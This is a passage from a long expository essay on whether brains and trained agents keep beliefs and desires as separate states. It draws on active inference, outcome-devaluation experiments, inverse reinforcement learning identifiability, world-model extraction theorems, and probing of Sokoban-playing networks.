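Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, replaces rewards with predictions. When a brain's prediction differs from what it senses, the brain can revise the prediction or act to make it true. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, an early statement of the theory, reports an agent that solved a standard reinforcement learning problem in a handful of trials by acting to fulfil learned expectations, without using a value function. If the theory is right, a single kind of state could serve as both belief and desire.

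Critics replied that an agent that only wants its predictions to come true should sit in a dark room, where it can predict everything. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum distinguish two answers. On the first, which they call optimistic predictive processing, agents stubbornly predict that their needs will be met. A hungry agent in a dark room still predicts a full stomach, and can only make this come true by leaving to find food.

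These stubborn predictions look like pushmi-pullyu states, since each represents how things are and leads the agent to make them that way. Yon and colleagues object that one state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be on the mug. In active inference, a prediction moves the hand because the brain gives it more weight than the evidence from the senses. Suppose the mug is 30 centimetres from my side. If the brain gives the prediction 90% of the weight, it will estimate that my hand is 27 centimetres from my side, which is nearly right as a goal but quite wrong as a belief. At 10%, the estimate is 3 centimetres, which is a better belief but doesn't do much to move the hand.

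People can adjust a reach while it is under way, which seems to require knowing both where the hand is and where it should go. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish the two, but they don't accept that this is true of every level. *Active inference and speech motor control* makes the same objection about speech movements.

The objection applies when one state has to represent both the agent's present position and the position it is trying to reach. Not every state that describes and directs has to do this. The hen's call describes where food is and directs the chicks to come, so its two contents don't compete. An intention to take the eight o'clock train concerns the future, so someone can have it while believing they are still at home.

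Junker and colleagues describe a further objection by the philosopher Colin Klein, which resembles the problem of the worthless cheese. If the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" is to make an agent drink, the agent must keep it despite evidence that it hasn't drunk for hours. Otherwise the agent could drop the prediction instead of drinking. But if the water is contaminated, the agent ought to revise the prediction. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would need a great many others like it. An agent with separate desires can keep its other beliefs and stop wanting the water.

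In the second answer, which Junker and colleagues call preference predictive processing, the agent compares policies by their expected free energy. This depends on how much uncertainty a policy would leave and how far its predicted outcomes would be from the agent's preferred outcomes. The agent represents its preferences as probabilities. Suppose it gives cheese a preferred probability of 0.8 and water 0.2, and is certain that turning left leads to cheese and turning right leads to water. The distance from its preferences is then the negative logarithm of the outcome's preferred probability, which is 0.22 for turning left and 1.61 for turning right. If its preferences change to 0.1 and 0.9, the distances become 2.30 and 0.11, and it immediately turns right.

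These preferences are probabilities, so researchers often call them prior beliefs. But standard versions store them in one matrix, C, and the agent's beliefs about its surroundings in two others, A and B, which change by different rules from C. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red and finds that its world is entirely blue. It comes to expect blue but still prefers red. They conclude that it has separate beliefs and desires, even if both are called beliefs.

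Some researchers who use active inference now agree. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Inference* that the theory "explicitly preserves" the structure of beliefs and desires. They illustrate it with an agent in a T-shaped maze that may get cheese or a shock and can look for a cue before it chooses.

Others still defend the original idea. *Born to act* equates desire with prediction, on the grounds that the brain desires only its own internal goal states. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, appeal to "first priors", predictions that take priority over others. But if these predictions take priority because they lead to action instead of giving way to evidence, they seem to differ from other predictions just as desires differ from beliefs.

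Treating action as inference also raises a technical difficulty. In perception, an agent infers hidden causes from observations it has already made. To infer its actions in the same way, it would have to treat a desired future observation as if it had already happened. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that the agent would then choose goals by how desirable they are, ignoring whether it can achieve them. An agent in the maze might pursue a feast behind a locked door instead of the water it could reach. Active inference tries to consider both how desirable a goal is and whether it can be achieved, without assuming the desired future, but the paper traces several problems in its formulations to how it does this.

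## Devaluation experiments with animals and people

The model-free agent in the maze kept turning left after it had learned, in the cheese room, that the cheese was worthless. Since about 1980, psychologists have used much the same experiment, called outcome devaluation, to test whether rats, and later people, act for the sake of an outcome.

### How the test works

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researcher then removes the lever and makes the pellets unattractive, either by giving the rat free pellets and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick, or by letting it eat pellets until it wants no more. Finally, the researcher returns the lever and compares the rat's rate of pressing with that of rats that still like the pellets.

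Pressing the lever brings no pellets in this last stage, so the rat has only what it learned earlier to go on. If pellets still came, even a rat that had no idea what the lever produced would soon press less, because each press would bring something disgusting.

Suppose the sight of the lever produces an undivided state that sets off pressing. Training strengthened this state because pressing brought food, but the state doesn't record what the food was. Sickness makes the rat dislike the pellets but leaves this state unchanged, so the rat should press as often as before. Now suppose the rat has one state that represents pressing as bringing pellets and another that represents pellets as worth having. Sickness changes the second state, and when the rat combines the two, it has less reason to press. Psychologists call pressing that drops in this way goal-directed, and pressing that persists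 habitual.

If the rat presses less after the outcome is devalued, this shows that it represents the outcome's value separately from the action, but that is only part of what a split system involves. An agent with a successor representation also passes the test, although its predictions depend on its own habits. So a rat could pass without having anything as widely useful as the belief about the umbrella.

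### Overtraining in rats

*Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes the early experiments. In 1980, Adams found that rats trained to press a lever for food pellets pressed just as often after the pellets had made them sick. But the next year, he and Anthony Dickinson found that rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less. Their rats had earned 50 pellets at one press each and another 50 at about nine presses each.

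In 1982, Adams compared several kinds of training to find out why rats sometimes failed the test. In each group, half the rats learned to dislike the pellets. The numbers below are the average presses each schedule required.

| Training | Presses | Pellets earned | Pressed less after sickness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every press rewarded | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Every press rewarded | 500 | 500 | No |
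| Mostly one press in nine rewarded, over 2 days | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Mostly one press in nine rewarded, over 10 days | 500 | 100 | No |
| Mostly one press in ten rewarded, short training | 550 | 100 | Yes |
| Mostly one press in ten rewarded, long training | 4,550 | 500 | No |
| Nine sessions of free pellets, then as in short training | 550 | 100 | No |

Among rats trained with a pellet for every press, the sickness reduced pressing in a test without pellets for those that had earned 100 pellets, but not for those that had earned 500. The sickness had put both groups off the pellets, since both pressed less than healthy rats once pellets arrived again.

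The habit seems to have depended on long experience of the pellets as well as on repeated pressing. Repetition alone doesn't explain the results from the other groups well. Rats that pressed 500 times in two days remained sensitive to the pellets' value, while rats that pressed 500 times over ten days did not. Rats that ate free pellets while the levers were out of reach also became insensitive, although they had pressed no more than rats that stayed sensitive.

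How pressing earns food also affects whether a rat keeps pressing after the food is devalued. On a ratio schedule, a rat earns a pellet after some number of presses, so pressing faster brings more food. On an interval schedule, a press earns a pellet only after some time has passed, so pressing faster brings little extra food. In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues gave rats the same short training on one schedule or the other. After the researchers paired the pellets with sickness, the ratio rats pressed less but the interval rats didn't, even when the researchers had matched the chance of reward per press or the time between rewards.

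Dickinson proposes that a rat acts for the outcome as long as it experiences a strong correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Garr, Bushra and colleagues tested this on interval schedules by giving different groups of rats different correlations. The rats remained goal-directed whatever the correlation, so Dickinson's explanation is doubtful, at least for these schedules.

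Overtraining doesn't always produce habits in rats either. In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to perform two actions for the same food, one much more than the other, and a third action for a different food. After sickness put the rats off the shared food, they cut back equally on both actions that had earned it. A later study by the same researchers even found that overtraining made rats more sensitive to devaluation. One suggestion is that having several actions and foods keeps the connection between each action and its result noticeable. If so, the evidence for habits comes mainly from rats trained to perform a single action for a single reward.

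Psychologists also test whether an animal can stop an action that becomes counterproductive. In 1998, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets. They then delivered sugar solution at random times, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever pressed the delaying lever less than the other. Rats that had earned 360 kept pressing both equally, which suggests that the consequences of pressing no longer controlled how much they pressed.

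### Attempts to overtrain people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the first experiment in which overtraining made people insensitive to devaluation. Their 31 volunteers trained for either one day or three, pressing keys for two kinds of snack. They then ate one snack until they no longer wanted it. In a test without rewards, the volunteers who had trained for three days distinguished less between the keys for the wanted and unwanted snacks than those who had trained for one.

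De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) later reported five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Two closely repeated the snack experiment, one with 64 people in New York and one with 51 in Amsterdam. The table gives the change in presses per second between the end of training and the unrewarded test.

| Group | Average presses in training | Change for the wanted snack | Change for the unwanted snack | Difference |
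|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1 day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
| New York, 3 days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
| Amsterdam, 1 day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 | 1.41 |
| Amsterdam, 3 days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 | 1.39 |

If overtraining produced habits, the difference should be smaller after three days of training. It was about the same in Amsterdam and slightly larger in New York. In both places, the data favoured by a factor of almost four a model in which training length had no effect on it.

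In another experiment, volunteers pressed a foot pedal when a signal warned of an electric shock to one wrist. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. The volunteers mostly stopped pressing for that wrist and kept protecting the other. There was no reliable difference between those who had practised each signal twice and those who had practised it 33 times. The results were less clear in a version with loud noises. People who had practised each signal 48 times were somewhat less selective than those who had practised it four times, but those who had practised it 96 times were not. In the remaining experiment, volunteers learned which key earned which coin, and an imaginary stock market crash then made some coins costly. They avoided the costly coins equally well whether they had seen the relevant cue 32 or 160 times.

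De Wit and colleagues' volunteers sometimes pressed for things they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments, but more training didn't make them do so more often. The researchers don't conclude that people have no habits. The training may have been too short, since one diary study found that people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit. The original experiment also took place in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made people less attentive to what they wanted.

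Another possibility is that the volunteers acquired habits and overrode them. A person who presses for an unwanted snack may have a strong habit or may be bad at taking the goal into account, and the devaluation test can't distinguish the two. Some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder do badly on such tests. In one study, their mistakes correlated with poor knowledge of which action led to which outcome, but not with how well they knew which action went with which cue. De Wit and colleagues think this points to weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

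More recent experiments have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the people who played most keenly, and so got the most practice and rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a single session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment. Changing the game reduced the share excluded to about 30%, but made the effect of overtraining slightly less reliable. They have not yet checked whether people who respond inflexibly in their task also do so in other habit tests.

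Different tests of habit may not measure the same thing. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared devaluation with a task in which people must make a new response to a familiar cue, and the two gave different results. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that the method in which an action prevents its own reward also failed to detect habit formation in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions will look like habits if a researcher doesn't devalue the outcome enough. For example, a person who is only fairly full of popcorn may go on pressing because they still want some.

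### Habits without values

Many researchers have identified habits with the stored action values of model-free learning. On this view, a rat that presses out of habit has a state like the maze agent's 9 for turning left. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits store no values, and that an action becomes habitual in a situation because the animal has often done it there, regardless of the outcome.

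In a simple version of their idea, each action has a habit strength *H* in each situation, which changes after every choice:

*H* ← *H* + α(*c* − *H*)

Here *c* is 1 if the animal took the action and 0 if it did something else, and α sets the speed of change. If α is 0.1 and *H* starts at 0, ten presses in a row raise it to 0.65 and ten more raise it to 0.88. These numbers would be the same if the presses earned nothing, because reward doesn't appear in the formula. Reward affects only a separate goal-directed process, which gets the rat to press in the first place. After devaluation, this process no longer drives pressing, but a strong enough habit can keep the rat pressing.

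Some evidence from people supports this. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that used a separate task to estimate how much each person relied on model-based and model-free learning. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, whereas reliance on model-free learning made no difference. If habits were model-free values, people who relied more on model-free learning should have adjusted less. In the phone game, an exploratory analysis linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour.

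Adams's rats are harder to explain by repetition alone, because some became insensitive to devaluation even though they had pressed no more than others that stayed sensitive. Miller and colleagues could say that the free pellets made food seem to depend less on pressing, which weakened the rats' goal-directed control, so that an ordinary habit produced the pressing.

Whether habits are pushmi-pullyu states depends on which of the two accounts is right. If a habit is a stored value, it both estimates a return and helps produce the action. If it is only a habit strength, it varies with how often the rat has pressed, but pressing succeeds if the lever delivers food, whether or not the strength accurately records past presses. Papineau's recipe would give the habit the content "pressing brings food here" if the habit serves the end of getting food. But on this account learning would have strengthened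 the habit just as much if no food had come, so getting food doesn't explain why learning kept it.

A defender of Millikan could appeal to evolution instead. Animals mostly repeat actions that have worked, so natural selection may have favoured a mechanism that makes repeated actions automatic. Each habit would then have the function of repeating a successful action, and would describe the situation as one where that action works. This content would be less specific than that of the hen's call, and if a rat formed a habit by repeating a useless action, the habit would be false. By Ward's standard, a habit might still be only a trigger.

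Devaluation experiments can't distinguish between the accounts, because both predict that habitual pressing will continue. A better experiment would have people repeat an action many times without reward and then test whether they keep doing it when it is inconvenient. Miller and colleagues' account predicts that they will, whereas the stored-value account gives no reason to expect it.

### Two states behind one action

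Rats that press a lever less after devaluation usually still press it sometimes. Butterfill (2022) presents this in *Lecture 02* as a puzzle from Dickinson's work. If the pressing is habitual, it's unclear why devaluation affects it at all, and if it is goal-directed, it's unclear why the rat presses for food it no longer wants. He answers that "habitual" describes the processes that guide an action, not the action itself, and that a goal-directed process and a habitual one can guide the same press.

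The remaining presses alone are weak evidence for this, because the rats may not have lost all their liking for the pellets, or some rats may have stopped while others carried on. Nelson's experiments give better evidence. After extended training had made rats insensitive to the value of their food, changing the schedule or the size of the reward made them sensitive to it again. The rats could have quickly relearned what pressing brought, but they may have known all along, and the habit may have kept this knowledge from affecting what they did.

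If so, there is no single answer to whether a rat has undivided states or a split system, even for one action. The rat may have a state that links the lever directly to pressing, along with separate states for what pressing brings and how good that is. The question has to be about a particular state, and the answer may depend on which state is in control at the time. In one field experiment that both Butterfill and de Wit and colleagues cite, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than people without one, even when it was stale and they disliked it. In a meeting room, the strength of their cinema habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate.

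## What behaviour alone can reveal about goals and beliefs

A rat that presses a lever less once the pellets it delivers have made it sick seems to combine knowledge of what the lever does with a dislike of the pellets. But a rat with the rule "press unless pellets have made you sick" would behave in the same way. Psychologists discount the rule because the rat never had a chance to learn it. If they knew only what the rat would do in every possible situation, and nothing about its learning or its brain, they couldn't rule it out. Several mathematical results show how much can be inferred from such a complete description of behaviour, called a policy.

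### One policy, any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could work out what people want from what they do. They assume the observer already knows a person's whole policy and how the environment works. A reward function represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. The observer has to work out both the reward function and the planner from the policy.

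Suppose the policy is that of the agent in the maze, which always turns left towards the cheese. At least three pairs fit it:

- The reward function gives 1 to turning left and 0 to turning right, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The reward function gives −1 to turning left and 0 to turning right, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- The reward function gives 0 to everything, and the planner always turns left.

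An agent that turns left in a maze might want to turn left, might want not to turn left but always do what it likes least, or might want nothing. Every reward function fits its behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and turns left. For example, the agent could want water and be very bad at getting it. Watching it in more mazes wouldn't settle what it wants, because a planner can specify what it does in all of them.

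When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. By this measure, the three pairs above are about as simple as any pair that fits, because a few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a program for each of them. Reversing the signs of both parts of a pair also barely changes the program's length. A realistic account of a person would be longer, because it would have to state, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why it affects her less when she buys wine.

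The claim about realistic accounts is supported by an argument, not a proof. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. Still, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone.

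Millikan's theory suggests that one of the ambiguities is less serious than it looks. If a state's content depends on how its consumer uses it, then a stored −10 for cheese directs an agent to cheese when the consumer picks the option with the lowest number, just as a stored 10 does when the consumer picks the highest. The two agents encode the goal differently, but they seem to have the same goal. This argument doesn't help with the agent that wants water and fails to get it.

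### Rational agents and reward shaping

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It usually starts by assuming that the agent is rational, or that it makes random mistakes, with worse mistakes being less likely. Either assumption rules out the hopeless water-seeker, but many reward functions still fit the behaviour.

The best-known ambiguity is potential shaping. We choose a number Φ(*s*), the potential, for each state, with 0 for the end of the trip. We then change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ as follows:

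*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Over a whole trip, the added amounts cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every route, so the ranking of routes doesn't change. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

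The table shows this for the maze, where cheese is worth 10, water is worth 6 and the discount is 0.9. In the third column, only the cheese room has a potential, of 10. In the last column, the potentials are 9 for the junction, 10 for the cheese room and 6 for the water room.

| Step | Original reward | Potential for the cheese room only | Potentials for all three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left into the cheese room | 0 | 9 | 0 |
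| Eat the cheese | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the cheese room without eating | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |
| Turn right into the water room | 0 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Drink the water | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Return from going left and eating | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Return from going right and drinking | 5.4 | 5.4 | −3.6 |

In all three versions, going left is better by 3.6. But in the third column the agent gets its reward for entering the cheese room and nothing for the cheese. In the last column, the best action at each step earns 0 and any other earns less, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would do as well as one that planned the whole trip. It wouldn't need to know that the left turn leads to food, because the reward for the turn already reflects this. So we can't tell from behaviour in this maze what the agent wants, or how much of its success comes from knowledge instead of from its reward function.

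Other reward functions can make the same actions best without being shaped versions of the original. If water were worth 1 instead of 6, the agent would still turn left, so an observer who saw only left turns couldn't tell whether the agent found water nearly as good as cheese or almost worthless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in all but the smallest environments, some reward functions have the same best actions but rank the remaining policies differently.

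Further assumptions reduce the number of reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues mention earlier findings that watching an agent perform several tasks reduces the ambiguity. New layouts aren't enough if the reward can depend on where each step leads, because the potentials cancel in any layout. It helps to assume that the reward depends only on the agent's present state. This rules out giving different adjustments to two actions in the same state, which potentials usually do because the actions lead to different places. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), such rewards can be determined up to an added constant, but only if the environment's transitions allow no shaping that depends on the state alone.

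The observer also has to be right about how the agent discounts the future. People often weigh an immediate reward far more heavily than they would if they discounted at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that in some environments, the behaviour of an agent that discounts this way doesn't reveal enough about its reward function to predict what an agent with the same rewards but a constant discount rate would do.

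### Reading a world model off a policy

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, instead assume that we know an agent's goals and ask what its policy reveals about its knowledge of the world.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states don't change, and the agent always knows which state it is in. It chooses each action deterministically from its history and a goal. A goal is to bring about some condition now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of such conditions, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

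The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth *n*, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. This requirement is a regret bound, because it limits how much worse the agent can do than the best possible agent.

A researcher can then extract a world model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. The researcher asks it to turn left or right and then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it turned left and the door opens at most six times, or if it turned right and the door opens more than six times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it should bet on the likelier result. The probability of more than six openings is 0.65, so a perfect agent turns right. If the researcher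 raises the limit to seven, the probability of at most seven openings is 0.62, so the agent turns left. It would switch like this only if the door opened between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pushes narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a complete model of the transitions.

An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong limit. *General agents contain world models*, a retitled version of the same paper, bounds the resulting error for a transition with true probability *P*:

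|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

When the probability is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.10 if the agent can handle goals of depth 50, and within about 0.03 if it can handle goals of depth 500. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets the bound for deep enough goals.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violated its assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so no useful regret bound applied. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

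The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only what they can achieve at the next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Agents that meet the bound imperfectly, or only up to some depth, can also be unaware of very rare transitions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. He also proves a version for agents that can't fully observe their state. It applies even to an agent to which every state looks the same, because the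 goals still refer to the real states, so the agent has to know which bet is more likely to succeed. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the transition probabilities.

### Agents with one built-in aim

Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Their agents receive the goal as an input, so a researcher can change the goal and leave everything else in place. The directive side is therefore separate from the descriptive side, at least where it enters the agent.

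We can't give a new goal to a chick, or to a network that has learned a single task and has no input for a goal. Suppose we know that the maze agent values cheese at 10 and water at 6, and that water is certain on the right. If it turns left, we can infer only that it treats the chance of cheese on the left as more than 60%. It would make the same turn at 61% as at 99%. To learn more, we would have to vary the rewards or the maze and see when the agent switches.

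Animals' changing needs make it easier to infer what they know from their behaviour. A rat that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty will reveal more about what it knows than one that only ever wants food, and devaluation works partly by changing the rat's preferences. An agent that always sought as much food as possible might also reveal much of what it knew through its choices among many different gambles. But we would first have to be sure that it wanted food, which we can't establish from its policy alone.

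Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A huge table with an action for every combination of history and goal would pass their test. The researcher could extract accurate probabilities from the table, although no entry would represent how often the door opens. Each entry would be tied to one action under one goal, much like the direct links in the wiring argument.

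Real agents couldn't store a table with an entry for every possible goal. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, and still exponentially if each goal offers only two alternatives. An agent of limited size that handles them all probably reuses what it knows. That is a good reason to look for a shared world model inside it, but the reason depends on the agent's limited size as well as its behaviour.

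### Whether a goal is there to measure

Some researchers have tried to measure how far a system pursues goals. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a particular goal. A mouse that always heads for the cheese would score higher on pursuing cheese than one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective.

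Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern unusual cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so behaviour can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, wandering at random is as good a way to reach it as any. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that better definitions could deal with such cases. MacDermott and colleagues already have a rule that a system can't be goal-directed towards an outcome it has no power to affect.

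A more serious problem is how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. Experiments can separate some of these, for example by replacing the cheese with cream cheese or feeding the mouse first, but there will always be finer distinctions. The indeterminacy Bergman describes in the frog's signal is similar. Some descriptions are still better than others. For example, if a mouse ignores cheese after a meal of grain, we have a reason to say that it wanted food.

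Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside would help. Different systems could pursue cheese by different mechanisms, so a probe that worked on one might fail on another. What a system's goal is may also depend partly on things outside it. A mouse that searches for something yellow may be searching for cheese, although nothing inside it distinguishes cheese from other yellow things. They cite a study in which cells in mouse brains tracked how far the animals had got through a task, and take it to show that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A state that tracks progress and guides the next step seems more like a pushmi-pullyu state than a desire.

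Rajcic and Søgaard's own experiment is weaker evidence. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But these networks only sorted points into groups and didn't act to bring anything about. The classifier also took weights as input, whereas probes usually take a network's activity. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used might explain the result.

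They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a particular model fits a system, not a property of the system. They recommend simulating agents in realistic settings and observing the agents' behaviour, without having to say what the agents want. This seems sensible for finding out whether an agent is dangerous, but it can't tell us whether the agent has separate states for facts and goals, since agents with and without them could do the same things in every simulation.

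### Same behaviour, different insides

These results don't show that an agent lacks a division between goals and beliefs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's third pair, which has no reward and a fixed rule, the rule could be the whole program of a model-based agent, including its separate records of where each turn leads and what cheese is worth. In their notation all of this belongs to the planner, and the reward function is still zero. So the pairs describe a policy, and their two parts needn't correspond to any parts of the agent.

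Two maze agents with identical policies could differ inside. One might be model-based, while the other has a table that lists an action for every possible history. We could stop the first agent seeking cheese by changing one record, but no single change to the table would do the same for the second. Whether an agent represents goals and facts separately depends on this kind of internal difference, so we can't settle it with a complete list of what the agent does. For the same reason, we can't conclude that an agent's states are undivided just because many pairs of goals and beliefs fit its behaviour.

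Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing so confidently that he may have a better one. She calls his bet. She might want the money and think she will win, or she might be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by losing. On this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice could be running a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Or she could be running one that estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, but they use different information and serve opposite goals.

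We can learn what Alice wants by reading her program only if its variables mean what their names suggest. If the number labelled as her chance of winning were really Bob's chance, the same line of code would make her call when she expected to lose. The states in a brain or a trained network have no labels, so we would have to use what each state responds to and what it does to work out whether it is an estimate, a goal or both.

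## Inside networks that play games and navigate

The most detailed work on what a trained network's states do is about networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around walls and onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, and it helps to work out moves in advance.

### Routes on a board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes and four targets. The training was model-free, so it rewarded the network for placing boxes and solving levels but didn't supply a model of the game. After 250 million moves, the network solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had practised on.

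The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, so a probe can examine one square at a time. The network updates these numbers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the direction, if any, in which the player would next step onto a square, and the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off it.

They scored the probes by F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect prediction. In the second layer, the probes for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. In the third layer, the probes for the player's steps scored between 0.80 and 0.84. Probes given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and at most 0.31 for the fourth. So the probes on the network's layers were mostly detecting something the network had computed.

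Together, the predictions for all 64 squares trace routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until the two parts meet. Some routes disappear when they turn out not to work. In one level, the network at first routed two boxes to the same target, then rerouted the box that could go elsewhere. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five moves at the start of a level, the routes predicted more accurately what it later did.

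To test whether the routes guide the player, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box could reach a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. At every move, the researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the correct direction to the first square of the long route until the player or box had set off. The table compares how often the network then solved the level by the long route with how often it did so after random edits of a similar size.

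| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | With random edits | Box takes the long route | With random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits varied widely in their success, but the real edits did better in every layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues illustrate, the decoded route changed along with the behaviour. They found similar signs of planning in a more ordinary network with no memory from one move to the next, and they obtained preliminary results with a small version of Pac-Man.

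### States that predict but don't steer

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied another network of the same design in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They count a plan as "causally represented" only if a simple probe can extract it and changing the network's state changes the plan it carries out. They tested both requirements on hard levels, which require looking far ahead.

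| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average success of edits | Success in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push from a square | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player's next move from a square | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target will receive a box next | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last column counts an edit as successful if it could send a box in at least one alternative direction without getting it stuck. This matters because the network often didn't follow edits that would have gotten a box stuck. When the researchers steered the network onto a poor route and then stopped editing, it usually switched to a better one.

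The bottom three rows look like forecasts without instructions. For example, one state seems to register which box comes next, yet changing it rarely changes which box the player moves. But the probe may have used numbers that merely vary with the next box and that the rest of the network ignores. Those numbers wouldn't describe anything in Millikan's sense, because they would have no consumer.

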